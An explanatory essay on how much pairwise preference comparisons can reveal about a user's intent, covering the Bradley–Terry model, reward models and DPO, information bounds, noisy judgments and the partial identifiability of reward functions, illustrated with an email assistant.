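# How much of a user's intent a few pairwise comparisons can specify

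## What a comparison asks and what it is meant to reveal

A pairwise comparison shows a person two options and records which one they prefer. Developers of AI systems use these comparisons to find out what people want. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training language models from human feedback, Lambert puts a practical reason first: people can tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves.

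Suppose a user sets up an assistant to handle their email. The assistant shows them two drafts of a reply to a supplier who has missed a deadline. One is three sentences long and asks for a new date; the other opens with good wishes and explains at some length why the date matters. The user picks the short one. After four more pairs, such as declining a meeting and thanking a colleague, the user has picked the shorter draft four times out of five. The assistant then writes all of the user's email, including a condolence note, a salary negotiation and a reply to a journalist. The user's intent is what they want from the assistant in all these cases, including the kinds that never came up in the five pairs. The five answers are evidence about a small part of that intent, and the assistant has to get the rest from somewhere else.

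Each answer carries little information. A choice between two drafts yields at most one bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so five choices yield at most five bits. A choice also doesn't reveal the reason for it. The user who picked the short reply may like brevity, dislike good wishes in business letters, or have felt that this supplier deserved no warmth. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, studied self-driving cars that learn a passenger's preferred driving style. Because a choice alone doesn't explain itself, they followed each comparison by asking which feature of the two drives mattered most to the choice.

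To write emails based on the user's answers, the assistant needs some version of a reward function, a rule that gives each output or course of action a number, with higher numbers for those that are more wanted. In the driving study, the reward was a weighted sum of seven features, including speed, distance to other cars and distance from the centre of the lane, so learning a passenger's taste meant finding seven weights. Nobody has such a list of features for emails, so developers train a network, the reward model, to estimate a reward function from comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers usually take an already trained language model, called the base model, replace its final output layer with one that produces a single number, and train the result on comparisons.

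An assistant also starts with assumptions about its user. These assumptions, before the user has answered anything, are its prior, and updating them on the user's answers gives the posterior. Basu and colleagues wrote their prior as a probability for each possible set of weights. A language model's prior is implicit in what it would have written for this user without the answers. If the five pairs concerned length and tone in routine business, the condolence note will come mostly from the prior.

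### The Bradley–Terry model

People do not always choose the option they like better. They skim, they get tired, and sometimes they hardly care. The Bradley–Terry model is the standard way to allow for this. It assumes that the chance of preferring A to B is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards, r(A) and r(B):

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

With equal rewards, the chance of choosing either option is 50%. A reward difference of 1 gives a 73% chance of choosing the better option, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%. If each short draft is worth exactly 1 more to the email user than its longer rival, five independent choices will all go to the short draft only about 21% of the time, and the majority will go to the long drafts about one time in eight. If the difference is 2.2, the majority will go to the long drafts less than one time in a hundred. How much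 the system can trust the same five answers therefore depends on how decisive the user is, and with only five answers it mostly has to assume that too.

Basu and colleagues tried to measure how reliably people answer. Their version of the formula multiplies the reward difference by a coefficient for that reliability. In a pilot with a few real users, they estimated the coefficient at 1.6 when people only compared two drives, and at 5.65 when people also named the feature that mattered. For a reward difference of 1, people would choose the better drive 83% of the time with the first coefficient and more than 99% of the time with the second. Asking for the feature may not explain the whole increase. When the program asked for it, it also picked pairs of drives that differed in only a few features, and such pairs are probably easier to judge.

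The Bradley-Terry model goes back to psychology and taste testing. In 1927, Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* showed how to place things like handwriting specimens on a scale using only judgements of better and worse. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the logistic version in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts that they had independently rediscovered a formula Ernst Zermelo devised for chess players in the 1920s. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out one of the model's known limits, which is that it cannot represent preferences that run in a circle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

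### How systems use comparisons today

Most comparisons are used in bulk for training. The reward model in *RightDiff* (2026) was built from a pool of about 109,000 pairs covering conversation, mathematics and code. With a reward model, a developer can train a language model to produce outputs that score higher, or can generate several outputs and keep the one with the best score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shorter route, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on preferred and rejected outputs, without a separate reward model. DPO makes the preferred output more probable relative to the rejected one, compared with the model before this training.

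Often no person makes the comparison. For the models in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers generated four responses to each prompt, scored them with another language model, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Those scores took the place of human judgments. One obvious motive is cost. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes that extra responses are cheap to generate, while human labels are expensive.

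None of this suits the email user, who has given five answers and will not give 109,000. With so few answers, a developer can put them in the prompt as examples or include a summary of them instead. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) takes this approach. A model that has already had general training on preferences infers a profile from three items in a user's history, and the profile becomes part of the prompt.

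Commercial products fall somewhere in between. The image generator Midjourney lets users rank pairs of pictures and adapts its output to their choices. According to Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards*, a user needs 40 ratings to get started, the profile should be fairly stable by 200, and 2,000 will still improve the results. "Stable" presumably means that further ratings no longer change the pictures much, which doesn't guarantee that the pictures match what the user wanted.

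### Three things "specify" can mean

Whether five or 40 ratings are enough to specify what someone wants depends on what "specify" means. Researchers use at least three different tests, and a result on one is weak evidence about the others.

The easiest task is choosing from a fixed menu. Bradley and Terry's paper contained a small example, which Bradley (1982) repeats in *Paired Comparisons*. Two tasters compared roast pork from hogs on three diets. Each taster judged every pair of diets five times, for fifteen answers per person.

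| | Taster 1 | Taster 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times diet 1 won | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Times diet 2 won | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Times diet 3 won | 7 | 3 | 10 |

Fifteen answers were enough to show that the first taster should not get diet 1, but they did not separate diets 2 and 3. For that taster, the fitted model gives diet 2 a 90% chance of being chosen over diet 1, which corresponds to the reward difference of 2.2 given above. The second taster chose diet 1 most often. When the two tasters' answers are pooled, the preferences nearly vanish, and the same could happen in any system that learns one reward function from many people. The task was small, though. The menu had three items, the tasters had tried all of them, and nobody asked what either would think of a food that wasn't on the menu, such as lamb.

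A harder test is predicting which of two new drafts the user would pick for a similar email, say to another late supplier. Liu and colleagues stress that there is no fixed list of items to rank here, because the system keeps generating new ones, so it needs a reward function that covers texts nobody has compared. Developers usually test this by holding back some comparisons and counting how often the reward model gives the higher number to the option the person chose. Lambert objects that this trains and tests the reward model on the wrong thing, since what matters is the behaviour of the system that someone trains with it. He calls high accuracy on such a test "a proxy for a proxy". For the email user, a reward model that has learned only "shorter is better" might predict the next ten choices about suppliers quite well and still make an assistant that follows it behave badly, for example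 by sending a one-line condolence note.

That leaves specifying behaviour in new kinds of situation, which the email user needs and which intent, as defined here, includes. It is also the least tested. *Direct Preference Optimization* listed as an open question how well models trained in this way generalise beyond the kind of data they saw in training, compared with learning from an explicit reward model. Basu and colleagues tested a mild form of this generalisation in simulation. The car planned its route with the learned weights in a range of test environments, and they measured how much reward it lost compared with the best possible route, judged by the simulated passenger's true weights. The passenger was built to care only about the same seven features in every environment. The reply to the journalist, by contrast, raises considerations that played no part in any of the five pairs, such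 as what is confidential and who else might read the message.

Some wishes concern how the assistant writes across many emails. For example, the user may want it to be as courteous to junior staff as to important clients. No pair of drafts to one recipient can show whether it is, because that also depends on what the assistant writes to everybody else. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study such wishes, which concern a whole decision rule, and prove that in the extreme case answers to single comparisons contain no information about them.

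### Changing the answers and changing the model

Suppose the assistant has now sent a hundred emails. To separate what the user contributed to them from what the system did, we can ask which part of the assistant's behaviour would change if the user had answered the five comparisons differently, and which part would change if the answers had stayed the same but the developer had used another base model.

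In the roast pork example, the Bradley–Terry formula contains no information about pork, so when two tasters get opposite rankings, the whole difference comes from their choices. A language model, by contrast, starts with a great deal of information from pretraining, which also affects the result. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings and varied only the base model, using either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each reward model then scored one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama versions gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, like "success", and the Gemma versions to words about relationships, like "love". More comparisons narrowed the gap, but it took roughly 100,000 to narrow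 it much. Those were general-purpose comparisons from existing collections, so a few well-aimed questions to one user might well have more effect per answer. Still, the choice between Llama's leaning and Gemma's was made by the developer who picked the base model, not by the people who supplied the comparisons.

The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images* reports the company's explanation that a typical prompt leaves many aspects of the picture undefined, and that before personalisation the model filled them in with its own "preferences", which mostly reflected those of the Midjourney community. Midjourney's help page, *Personalization*, describes a setting from 0 to 1,000 that controls how strongly the user's profile counts. By running the same prompt at a low and a high value, a user can see roughly which parts of the picture depend on their rankings,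 but not what those rankings would have produced on a different model.

Some behaviour, such as the tone of the condolence note, can depend on both the user's answers and the base model. From the user's five answers, four of them for the shorter draft, one base model might learn to be blunt with everyone, and another to be brief only with suppliers. Other behaviour would change with neither the answers nor the model. For example, almost any current model would spell the supplier's name correctly, whichever drafts the user had picked.

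## How many possibilities a few answers can tell apart

Each of the email user's five answers had two possible outcomes, so together they could have come out in 2^5 = 32 ways. If the assistant has no other information about its users, it treats two people who give the same five answers the same way, however much they differ. Five answers can therefore sort users into at most 32 groups, and in general k answers can separate at most 2^k possibilities. Letting each question depend on the earlier answers doesn't raise this limit, because every question still has only two outcomes. Telling N possibilities apart therefore takes at least log₂ N comparisons, rounded up.

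Ten answers can tell apart at most 1,024 complete descriptions of a user. But just twenty yes-or-no traits, such as whether the user likes jokes or signs with a first name, already allow about a million descriptions. After ten answers, an average of at least 1,024 of these still fit, and the assistant has to choose among them on other grounds.

The bound limits the number of descriptions but not their length. A company could write 1,024 user profiles of a hundred pages each and use ten answers to pick one. The resulting assistant would behave in a very specific way, but nearly all of the detail would come from the people who wrote the profiles.

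### Ranking ten items and choosing among twenty drafts

Ten items can be ranked in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 21.8, so ranking ten items takes at least 22 comparisons. The best sorting methods never need more than 22, even though there are 45 possible pairs, because they skip comparisons whose answers follow from earlier ones. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, they don't need to compare A with C.

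If nothing relates the drafts to each other, finding the best of 20 takes 19 comparisons. The system can't rule out a draft until it has lost at least once, and each comparison produces only one loser. A knockout tournament finds the best draft in exactly 19. Counting the possible answers gives a lower bound of only five comparisons, since four answers separate 16 possibilities and five separate 32. But to finish in five, the system would need questions that each eliminate about half the remaining candidates, and a question like "do you prefer draft 3 or draft 8?" eliminates only one.

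Now suppose that the drafts differ only in length, and that the user has an ideal length and likes a draft less the further it is from that ideal. The system orders the drafts from shortest to longest and asks the user to compare the tenth and eleventh. If the user prefers the tenth, the best draft must be among the ten shortest. The next question, about the fifth and sixth, leaves five candidates, and three more questions leave one. So five comparisons are enough after all, because an answer can now rule out drafts the user hasn't seen. This depends on knowing that only length matters, which the user didn't tell the system.

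Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of an eye doctor who finds a good lens prescription among millions of possible ones by asking "better or worse?" a handful of times. This works because the doctor already understands how prescriptions relate to one another.

### Items on a map

Jamieson and Nowak worked out how much such knowledge reduces the number of comparisons needed to rank items. They represent each item as a known point in d-dimensional space, with similar items close together. The user is an unknown point in the same space and always prefers the nearer of two items.

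In two dimensions, the line halfway between two items separates the users who prefer the first from those who prefer the second, so an answer shows which side of the line the user is on. Ten items have 45 such lines, which cut the plane into 916 regions. All users in a region rank the items the same way, so only 916 of the 3.6 million orders can occur. The table applies the counting formula that Jamieson and Nowak use to ten items in spaces of different sizes.

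| What the system knows about ten items | Possible rankings | Minimum comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Their places on a line | 46 | 6 |
| Their places in a plane | 916 | 10 |
| Their places in three dimensions | 10,366 | 14 |
| Nothing | 3,628,800 | 22 |

The saving disappears as dimensions are added. In nine dimensions, ten items can again be ranked in every possible order. For long lists, the number of possible rankings grows roughly as n^(2d), where n is the number of items and d is the number of dimensions, so the minimum number of comparisons grows in proportion to d log n.

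Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm gets close to this minimum on average. It takes the items in random order and compares each new one with those already ranked, skipping any question whose answer follows from earlier answers and the map. A question is still open only if its dividing line crosses the region where the user might still be. That region shrinks as answers come in, so once k items are in order, the chance that a given question about the next item is still open is at most proportional to d/k². The next item has k possible questions, so it needs about d/k of them on average, which adds up to a total on the order of d log n over all the items. In simulations with 100 items, in spaces of one to 100 dimensions, the algorithm never needed more than twice the minimum. Some arrangements of items, even in a plane, can force it to ask n − 1 questions or more.

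Choosing the pairs at random loses most of this advantage. To determine the ranking, the chosen pairs must cover every line that borders the user's region, and a random selection easily misses one. For 100 items in a plane, Jamieson and Nowak's formula implies that a random selection needs about 3,500 of the 4,950 pairs for even a 50% chance of determining the whole ranking, compared with a theoretical minimum of 24. With more dimensions, the share of pairs needed gets closer to 100%. Getting a rough idea of the user's taste takes far fewer random questions than recovering the exact ranking.

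The same geometry applies to a reward function that is a weighted sum of features, like the seven-feature one for driving in Basu and colleagues' study. Suppose an email assistant's reward function has two features, brevity and warmth. One draft scores two points higher on brevity and one point lower on warmth than its rival. A user who picks it values two points of brevity more than one point of warmth. In the next pair, the shorter draft is one point higher on brevity and one point lower on warmth, and the user picks the warmer one. Together, the two answers put the weight on warmth between one and two times the weight on brevity. Each answer corresponds to a line through the space of possible weights and rules out the weights on one side of it. With three weights the line becomes a plane, and with seven it becomes a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent.

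At best, each answer halves the region where the user's preferred point could lie. In many dimensions, half the region can be nearly as wide as the whole in every direction. Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, proved that for any way of choosing the questions, the typical error in the user's estimated location after k answers in d dimensions cannot fall faster than 2^(−k/d). Ten answers can reduce this lower limit to 1/32 of its starting value in two dimensions, but only to about 93% in a hundred dimensions.

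A reliable map with few dimensions thus helps a great deal, but someone has to build it. Canal and colleagues tested their method with simulated users on a map of 10,000 foods. The map was built from 958,479 answers that other people had given about which foods resemble each other. Canal and colleagues state that they don't count these answers toward the number needed to learn one user's taste. That is reasonable if thousands of users share the map, but the method still depends on nearly a million answers from other people in addition to the few from each user.

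Some assumptions barely reduce the number of comparisons needed. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) compares ranking algorithms that assume the Bradley–Terry model with algorithms that assume nothing about how the chances of winning relate to each other. As long as both items in every pair have a real chance of winning, the assumption reduces the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor. The likely reason is that the model describes how often the better item wins but still gives every item a separate unknown reward, so learning that a user likes one draft tells the system nothing about a similar one.

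### When some answers are wrong

So far the user has always picked the option they like better. Suppose instead that they do so 90% of the time, and that each mistake is independent of the others. Before the answer, the system considers both preferences equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. After it, the system is 90% sure. The uncertainty that remains is the binary entropy of the error rate p:

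H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For p = 0.1, H(p) is 0.47 bits, so the answer supplies 1 − H(p), or about 0.53 bits. An error rate of one in ten removes nearly half the information because the system can't identify which answers are wrong. At 75% reliability an answer carries about 0.19 bits, and at 50% it carries none.

| Reliability of each answer | Bits per answer | Possibilities ten answers can separate | Comparisons to rank ten items, at least |
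|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1,024 | 22 |
| 90% | 0.53 | about 40 | about 41 |
| 80% | 0.28 | about 7 | about 78 |
| 75% | 0.19 | about 4 | about 115 |

The last column divides the 21.8 bits in a ranking by the bits per answer, which still underestimates how many answers are needed. In *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, Gu and Xu (2023) proved how many noisy comparisons it takes to sort a long list with almost no risk of error. Their formula gives about 2.3 times the noiseless number when answers are 90% reliable and 6.6 times when they are 75% reliable. Dividing by the bits per answer gives only 1.9 and 5.3 times.

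The most direct way to test how reliably people judge the output of language models is to ask the same person the same question again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on a profile of the participant. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time.

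If each answer matches a stable preference with probability q, and mistakes are independent, two answers to the same comparison agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Setting that to 0.68 gives q = 0.8, so each answer carries about 0.28 bits and ten answers separate about seven possibilities. With only 75 repeats, the information per answer could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.45 bits. Participants could also call the two options "about the same", and the study counted a repeat as agreement only if they chose the same side both times, so some apparent reversals may have been ties the second time.

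Agreement between different people is easier to measure, but it is a different quantity. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Some of their disagreement must reflect real differences in taste. A system that serves one user needs to learn such differences, so treating all of the disagreement as noise would be wrong.

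Reliability also depends on the pair. Participants in the memory study chose the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much" better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly" better. By the same calculation, a "much" judgment carries about 0.38 bits and a "slightly" judgment about 0.13. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern between people. Five annotators judged 120 pairs of answers. They agreed well when both people being compared picked a side, and in 63% of their disagreements one person called a tie while the other picked a side.

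It might therefore help to ask how strong the preference is. With five possible answers, from "much worse" to "much better", the most an answer can convey rises from one bit to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, found that reward models trained on such graded answers predicted preferences more accurately than models trained on plain choices, including on kinds of data absent from their training. They note that Meta collected four grades of preference for Llama 3, then merged the top two for training and discarded the rest. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) reports that people preferred the models trained on answers about how much better one option was. Each answer must convey much less than 2.3 bits, though, if people are as inconsistent about "slightly" as they were in the memory study.

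All these calculations assume that wrong answers are independent slips, which the system could reduce by repeating a question and taking the majority answer. Jamieson and Nowak point out that a single person may well give the same wrong answer every time, in which case repetition doesn't help. No method can then reliably distinguish two rankings that differ only in that pair.

A more serious problem is that people may not always have a stable preference for their answers to match. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the one they had picked. Participants didn't object in 91% of these cases, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. This suggests that many people held their preferences loosely. It doesn't prove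 that the original choices were arbitrary, since people can forget a choice they made for good reasons, and 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports similar evidence from PRISM, a dataset in which people score responses from language models. The typical annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart to more than half of the closely similar items they had rated. If wording or mood partly creates the preference, many answers will err in the same direction, and the bits-per-answer formula will overstate what the system has learned.

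### The label and the text

A system that trains on comparisons receives the texts being compared as well as the user's choices, and the texts contain far more information. Language models can be used to measure how much. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss, the quantity that a language model's first stage of training reduces, measures how well the model compresses text. The less probable a text is under the model, the more bits it takes to store. If a good model needs roughly one bit per character, a 300-word email of 1,800 characters contains about 1,800 bits, and the label that marks it as the preferred draft adds at most one bit.

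The source of the other 1,800 bits depends on who wrote the email. If the user wrote it, they come from the user, and the text demonstrates what the user wants. If a language model wrote both drafts, the user only chose between them, and everything else in the chosen draft reflects the model's tendencies and the randomness in how it generates text. If the user edits the draft, some of the bits come from the user and some from the model. In the memory study, GPT-5.2, Gemini-3.1-Pro and Claude-Opus-5 wrote all the candidates, and another language model selected which 15 of 100 pairs each participant would see. The participants did supply the questions, which also provide some information about them.

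Training can pass the whole text on to the finished system. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, analysed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model. In the ideal case, they show, this training multiplies the original probability of each output by a factor that depends on how much more common that output is among the preferred texts than among the rejected ones:

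new probability ∝ original probability × (frequency among preferred / frequency among rejected)^(1/β)

Here β controls how close the trained model stays to the original model. If β is 1 and the rejected texts come from the original model, the formula reduces to a text's frequency among the preferred texts, and the trained model imitates those texts.

If both of the email user's drafts end with "Kind regards", the sign-off is equally common on both sides, so under the formula training neither promotes nor discourages it. But if the short draft happens to end with "Thanks" and the long one with "Kind regards", training promotes "Thanks" along with brevity, although the user may not have noticed the sign-off. Such accidents should mostly cancel out over thousands of pairs, but they may not over five.

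Experiments confirm that the texts matter apart from the labels. When Pan and colleagues kept the preferred texts fixed and varied the quality of the rejected ones, the trained model hardly changed. When they improved the preferred texts, the model got better. *AIR* (2025) held the difference in quality within each pair constant and varied the overall level. A pair scored 9 and 7 has the same gap and the same label as a pair scored 3 and 1. Models trained on the high-scoring pairs did 9.35 points better overall across the benchmarks. Both experiments measured general quality rather than fit to one person. They show that a model learns much more from a pair than the label, but not whether a particular user would want what it learns.

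The texts also limit what the user can ask for. Pan and colleagues prove that, in their idealised setting, this kind of training never raises the probability of an excellent response that appears in none of the pairs. The limit is looser in a real network, where training on one text also shifts the probability of similar ones. Still, if the user would have liked a reply that offers the supplier a phone call, and no draft offers one, they can't express that by choosing between drafts.

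### A perfect fit to the wrong description

The counting bounds are upper limits on how many descriptions the answers can separate. They don't show whether the system considered the right description. Suppose the email assistant assumes that users differ only in how much they value brevity and warmth, but the user picked the short reply because this supplier had already missed three deadlines. The assistant will still find weights for brevity and warmth that fit the answer, and it will use them when it writes the condolence note.

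An efficient system can be especially slow to detect such a mistake. Jamieson and Nowak's basic algorithm asks a question only if both answers are still possible on its map. Some location on the map will therefore fit any answer the user gives, so the algorithm always ends with a ranking that agrees with every answer, even if the user's taste has nothing to do with the map. A wrong map could be exposed only by questions whose answers are already implied by the map and the earlier answers, and the algorithm skips those questions to save the user time.

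Jamieson and Nowak's test on human data shows how large the problem can be. They used people's judgments of how similar 100 audio signals were, which earlier work suggested would fit a map of two or three dimensions. The task was to rank, for each signal, the others by similarity to it. In two dimensions, an error-tolerant version of the algorithm used 14.5% of the comparisons, and its ranking conflicted with 31% of the human judgments. The map, built from the full set of judgments, conflicted with 23% of them. Some of that 23% is probably human inconsistency, but more questions on the same map would not have reduced it. Adding a third dimension reduced it only to 21%.

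## What stays ambiguous however many comparisons are collected

Even if the email user compared every pair of drafts any number of times, some uncertainty about the user would remain, because different reward functions can lead to exactly the same answers. If one reward function gives every draft 10 points more than another, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts the same choices from both, since it uses only differences between rewards. Statisticians usually settle this by convention, for example by making the scores add up to zero, as Fang and colleagues describe.

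Adding 10 points to every draft's score does no harm, because the assistant still picks the same draft. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) generalised this into a test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For each kind of data, reward functions fall into groups whose members would all produce the same data. Even unlimited data can only show which group contains the user's reward function, so that function is partially identifiable. The ambiguity matters only if functions in the same group lead to different behaviour. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, and g(R) the behaviour that a system would derive from R. The data is good enough for deriving that behaviour if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

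An ambiguity that is harmless in one use can cause problems in another. The email user only compares drafts of the same email, so their answers don't show whether the best supplier email is worth more to them than the best condolence note. That makes no difference to an assistant that picks the best draft for each email. But if the developer adds a rule that the assistant must ask for help whenever no draft scores above 5, whether it asks depends on a number that the comparisons didn't determine.

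### Tasks with several steps

An email task often takes several steps, such as checking a detail with the user, sending the message and following up, and Skalse and colleagues study multi-step tasks of this kind. At each step, an action moves the task from one state to another, and the reward function assigns a number to that transition. A trajectory is a complete course of events from the start of the task, and a fragment is any finite stretch of events, even an empty one. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount rate γ, a number below 1, so later rewards count for less. When people compare two trajectories or fragments, the Bradley–Terry formula uses the total reward of each to give the probability that people choose it. If people never make mistakes, they always choose the one with the higher total.

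| What people compare | What unlimited answers leave open |
|---|---|
| Fragments, with Bradley–Terry noise | Rewards of impossible transitions |
| Whole trajectories, with Bradley–Terry noise | Potential shaping, and rewards of transitions that no trajectory reaches |
| Fragments, without mistakes | Rewards of impossible transitions, the overall scale and, in some tasks, nearly everything about the strength of preferences |
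| Whole trajectories, without mistakes | At least potential shaping, the overall scale and rewards of unreachable transitions |

Noisy comparisons of fragments determine the most about the reward function, because they can isolate a single transition. The user compares one transition with an empty fragment, whose total reward is 0. If they choose the transition 73% of the time, its reward is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Repeating this for every possible transition recovers the whole reward function.

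Comparisons of whole trajectories can't isolate single steps, so they can't distinguish between reward functions that differ only by what reinforcement learning researchers call potential shaping. Potential shaping assigns each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), with 0 for states that end the task, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every transition from s to s′. In the discounted total for a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel except for the one from the starting state. If all starting states have the same number, every total shifts by the same amount and every comparison has the same result as before.

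Take an email task with three states: Request, where it starts; Checked, where the user has approved a draft; and Sent, where it ends. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 for Checked and 0 for the other two.

| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Request to Sent | 2 | 2 |
| Request to Checked | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 8 |
| Checked to Sent | 4 | 4 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −6 |

Sending at once is worth 2 under both reward functions. Checking first is worth −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6 under the original and 8 + 0.9 × (−6) = 2.6 under the shaped version. Comparisons of complete trajectories therefore cannot distinguish a user who finds being asked slightly annoying but values an email they have approved, as in the original, from one who loves being asked and hates it when the approved email goes out, as in the shaped version.

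An assistant that plans to the end of the task will check first under both the original and the shaped rewards. Andrew Ng and others proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which behaviour is best, as Skalse and colleagues note. But an assistant that looks only one step ahead would send at once under the original rewards, where sending earns 2 and checking earns −1, and check first under the shaped rewards, where checking earns 8 and sending earns 2.

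Unreachable transitions are a more practical worry. If the assistant had no access to attachments when the user compared its work, none of the user's answers bear on whether it should forward a confidential one. If the developer adds that access later, the reward for forwarding it will be whatever value training happened to produce. Skalse and colleagues point out that when the reachable states differ a lot from those in training, the learned reward depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to favor some solutions over others.

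### Why noisy answers can reveal more than perfect ones

Comparisons with mistakes leave less ambiguity about what a user wants than comparisons without them, because the frequency of mistakes shows how close two options are. A user who never errs picks the better draft every time, whether it is slightly better or far better, whereas a user who follows the Bradley–Terry model picks it, for example, 55% of the time when the difference is small and 99% of the time when it is large.

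*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where this ambiguity affects what the system should do. A safe action always yields 0, while a risky action has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The risky action is better on average if the win is worth 11, but worse if it is worth 9. For the email user, the gamble could be a tough reply that either gets a discount or loses the supplier. Perfect comparisons of the three outcomes rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss last whether the win is worth 9 or 11, so they can't determine whether to gamble.

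Noisy comparisons could in principle show whether the win is worth 11 or 9, but only with a great many answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a user would mistakenly prefer the safe result to the win about once in 60,000 answers if the win is worth 11, and once in 8,100 if it is worth 9. Even if all the rewards were a tenth as large, the user would prefer the win 75% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second. Telling those two rates apart with 95% reliability would take roughly 1,400 answers to that one question.

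The result also depends on the exact form of the noise. If the user misclicks one time in ten on every pair, the frequencies are the same for close and distant options and reveal only the order. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about other kinds of noise. The repeated judgments in the memory study suggested that people are more consistent about strong preferences, but that is far from confirming a logistic curve. If one person gives the same answer every time, there are no frequencies to measure.

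It is much more efficient to ask whether the user would rather send the safe reply or the tough one, which has an even chance of winning a discount or losing the supplier. A single reliable answer shows whether the discount is worth more than 10. Skalse and colleagues prove that perfect comparisons between gambles over whole trajectories determine the reward function up to its overall scale, potential shaping and unreachable transitions. These comparisons therefore fix the strengths of preference that perfect comparisons between guaranteed outcomes leave open, without relying on the user's mistakes.

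### Using the reward function somewhere new

Suppose a tough reply to a supplier gets a discount half the time and silence the other half, and we can infer from the data only that the reply's average reward is 0. The discount could be worth 10 and the silence −10, or both could be worth 0. If a new supplier stays silent 90% of the time, the reply's average reward is −8 in the first case and still 0 in the second.

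Skalse and colleagues consider an action whose chances of leading to each possible next state differ between the old environment and the new one. They prove that, for any number, some reward function fits the old data perfectly and gives the action that number as its average reward in the new environment. If enough actions change in this way, the old data places essentially no constraint on the new behaviour.

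The theorem applies only if the data leave the reward free to shift between the possible next states as long as its average over them stays the same. Demonstrations meet this condition because someone who chooses an action before seeing its result can only go by the average. Noisy comparisons of completed trajectories do not meet it, because people see what actually happened. The condition also fails if the reward depends only on the state and the action, not on the next state.

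The email user compares drafts before anyone has replied. The theorem applies if they judge each draft by how the supplier will probably react, because their choices then depend only on averages, but not if they care only about the text. A developer who wants the answers to apply to other suppliers too could show the user whole exchanges, including the replies.

### Telling what people want from how they err

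So far we have assumed that we know how a person's wants lead to their choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers the case where we don't. It describes a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, and very different combinations of reward function and planner can explain it perfectly. The person might want nothing and have a planner that produces this behaviour regardless, they might want exactly what they do at every moment, or they might want the opposite and always pick the worst action available.

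More generally, reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. The same happens in the Bradley–Terry model. The user picks the short draft 73% of the time if short drafts are worth 1 more and the reliability coefficient is 1, or if short drafts are worth 1 less and the coefficient is −1. Observing the person in more situations doesn't help tell the two explanations apart, because each fits their behaviour in every situation.

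Scientists usually choose between competing explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any explanation must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, and each of the three absurd ones adds only a few lines of code to that, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing an explanation also takes only a few lines, so preferring the simplest explanation can't distinguish the right reward function from its exact opposite. The proofs assume a programming language in which these operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages. The results still hold when simplicity is measured by running time as well as length.

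The paper also conjectures that the sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. For example, in one experiment it cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even without this conjecture, simplicity is not enough to identify the right reward function, because a reward function and its opposite tie on simplicity.

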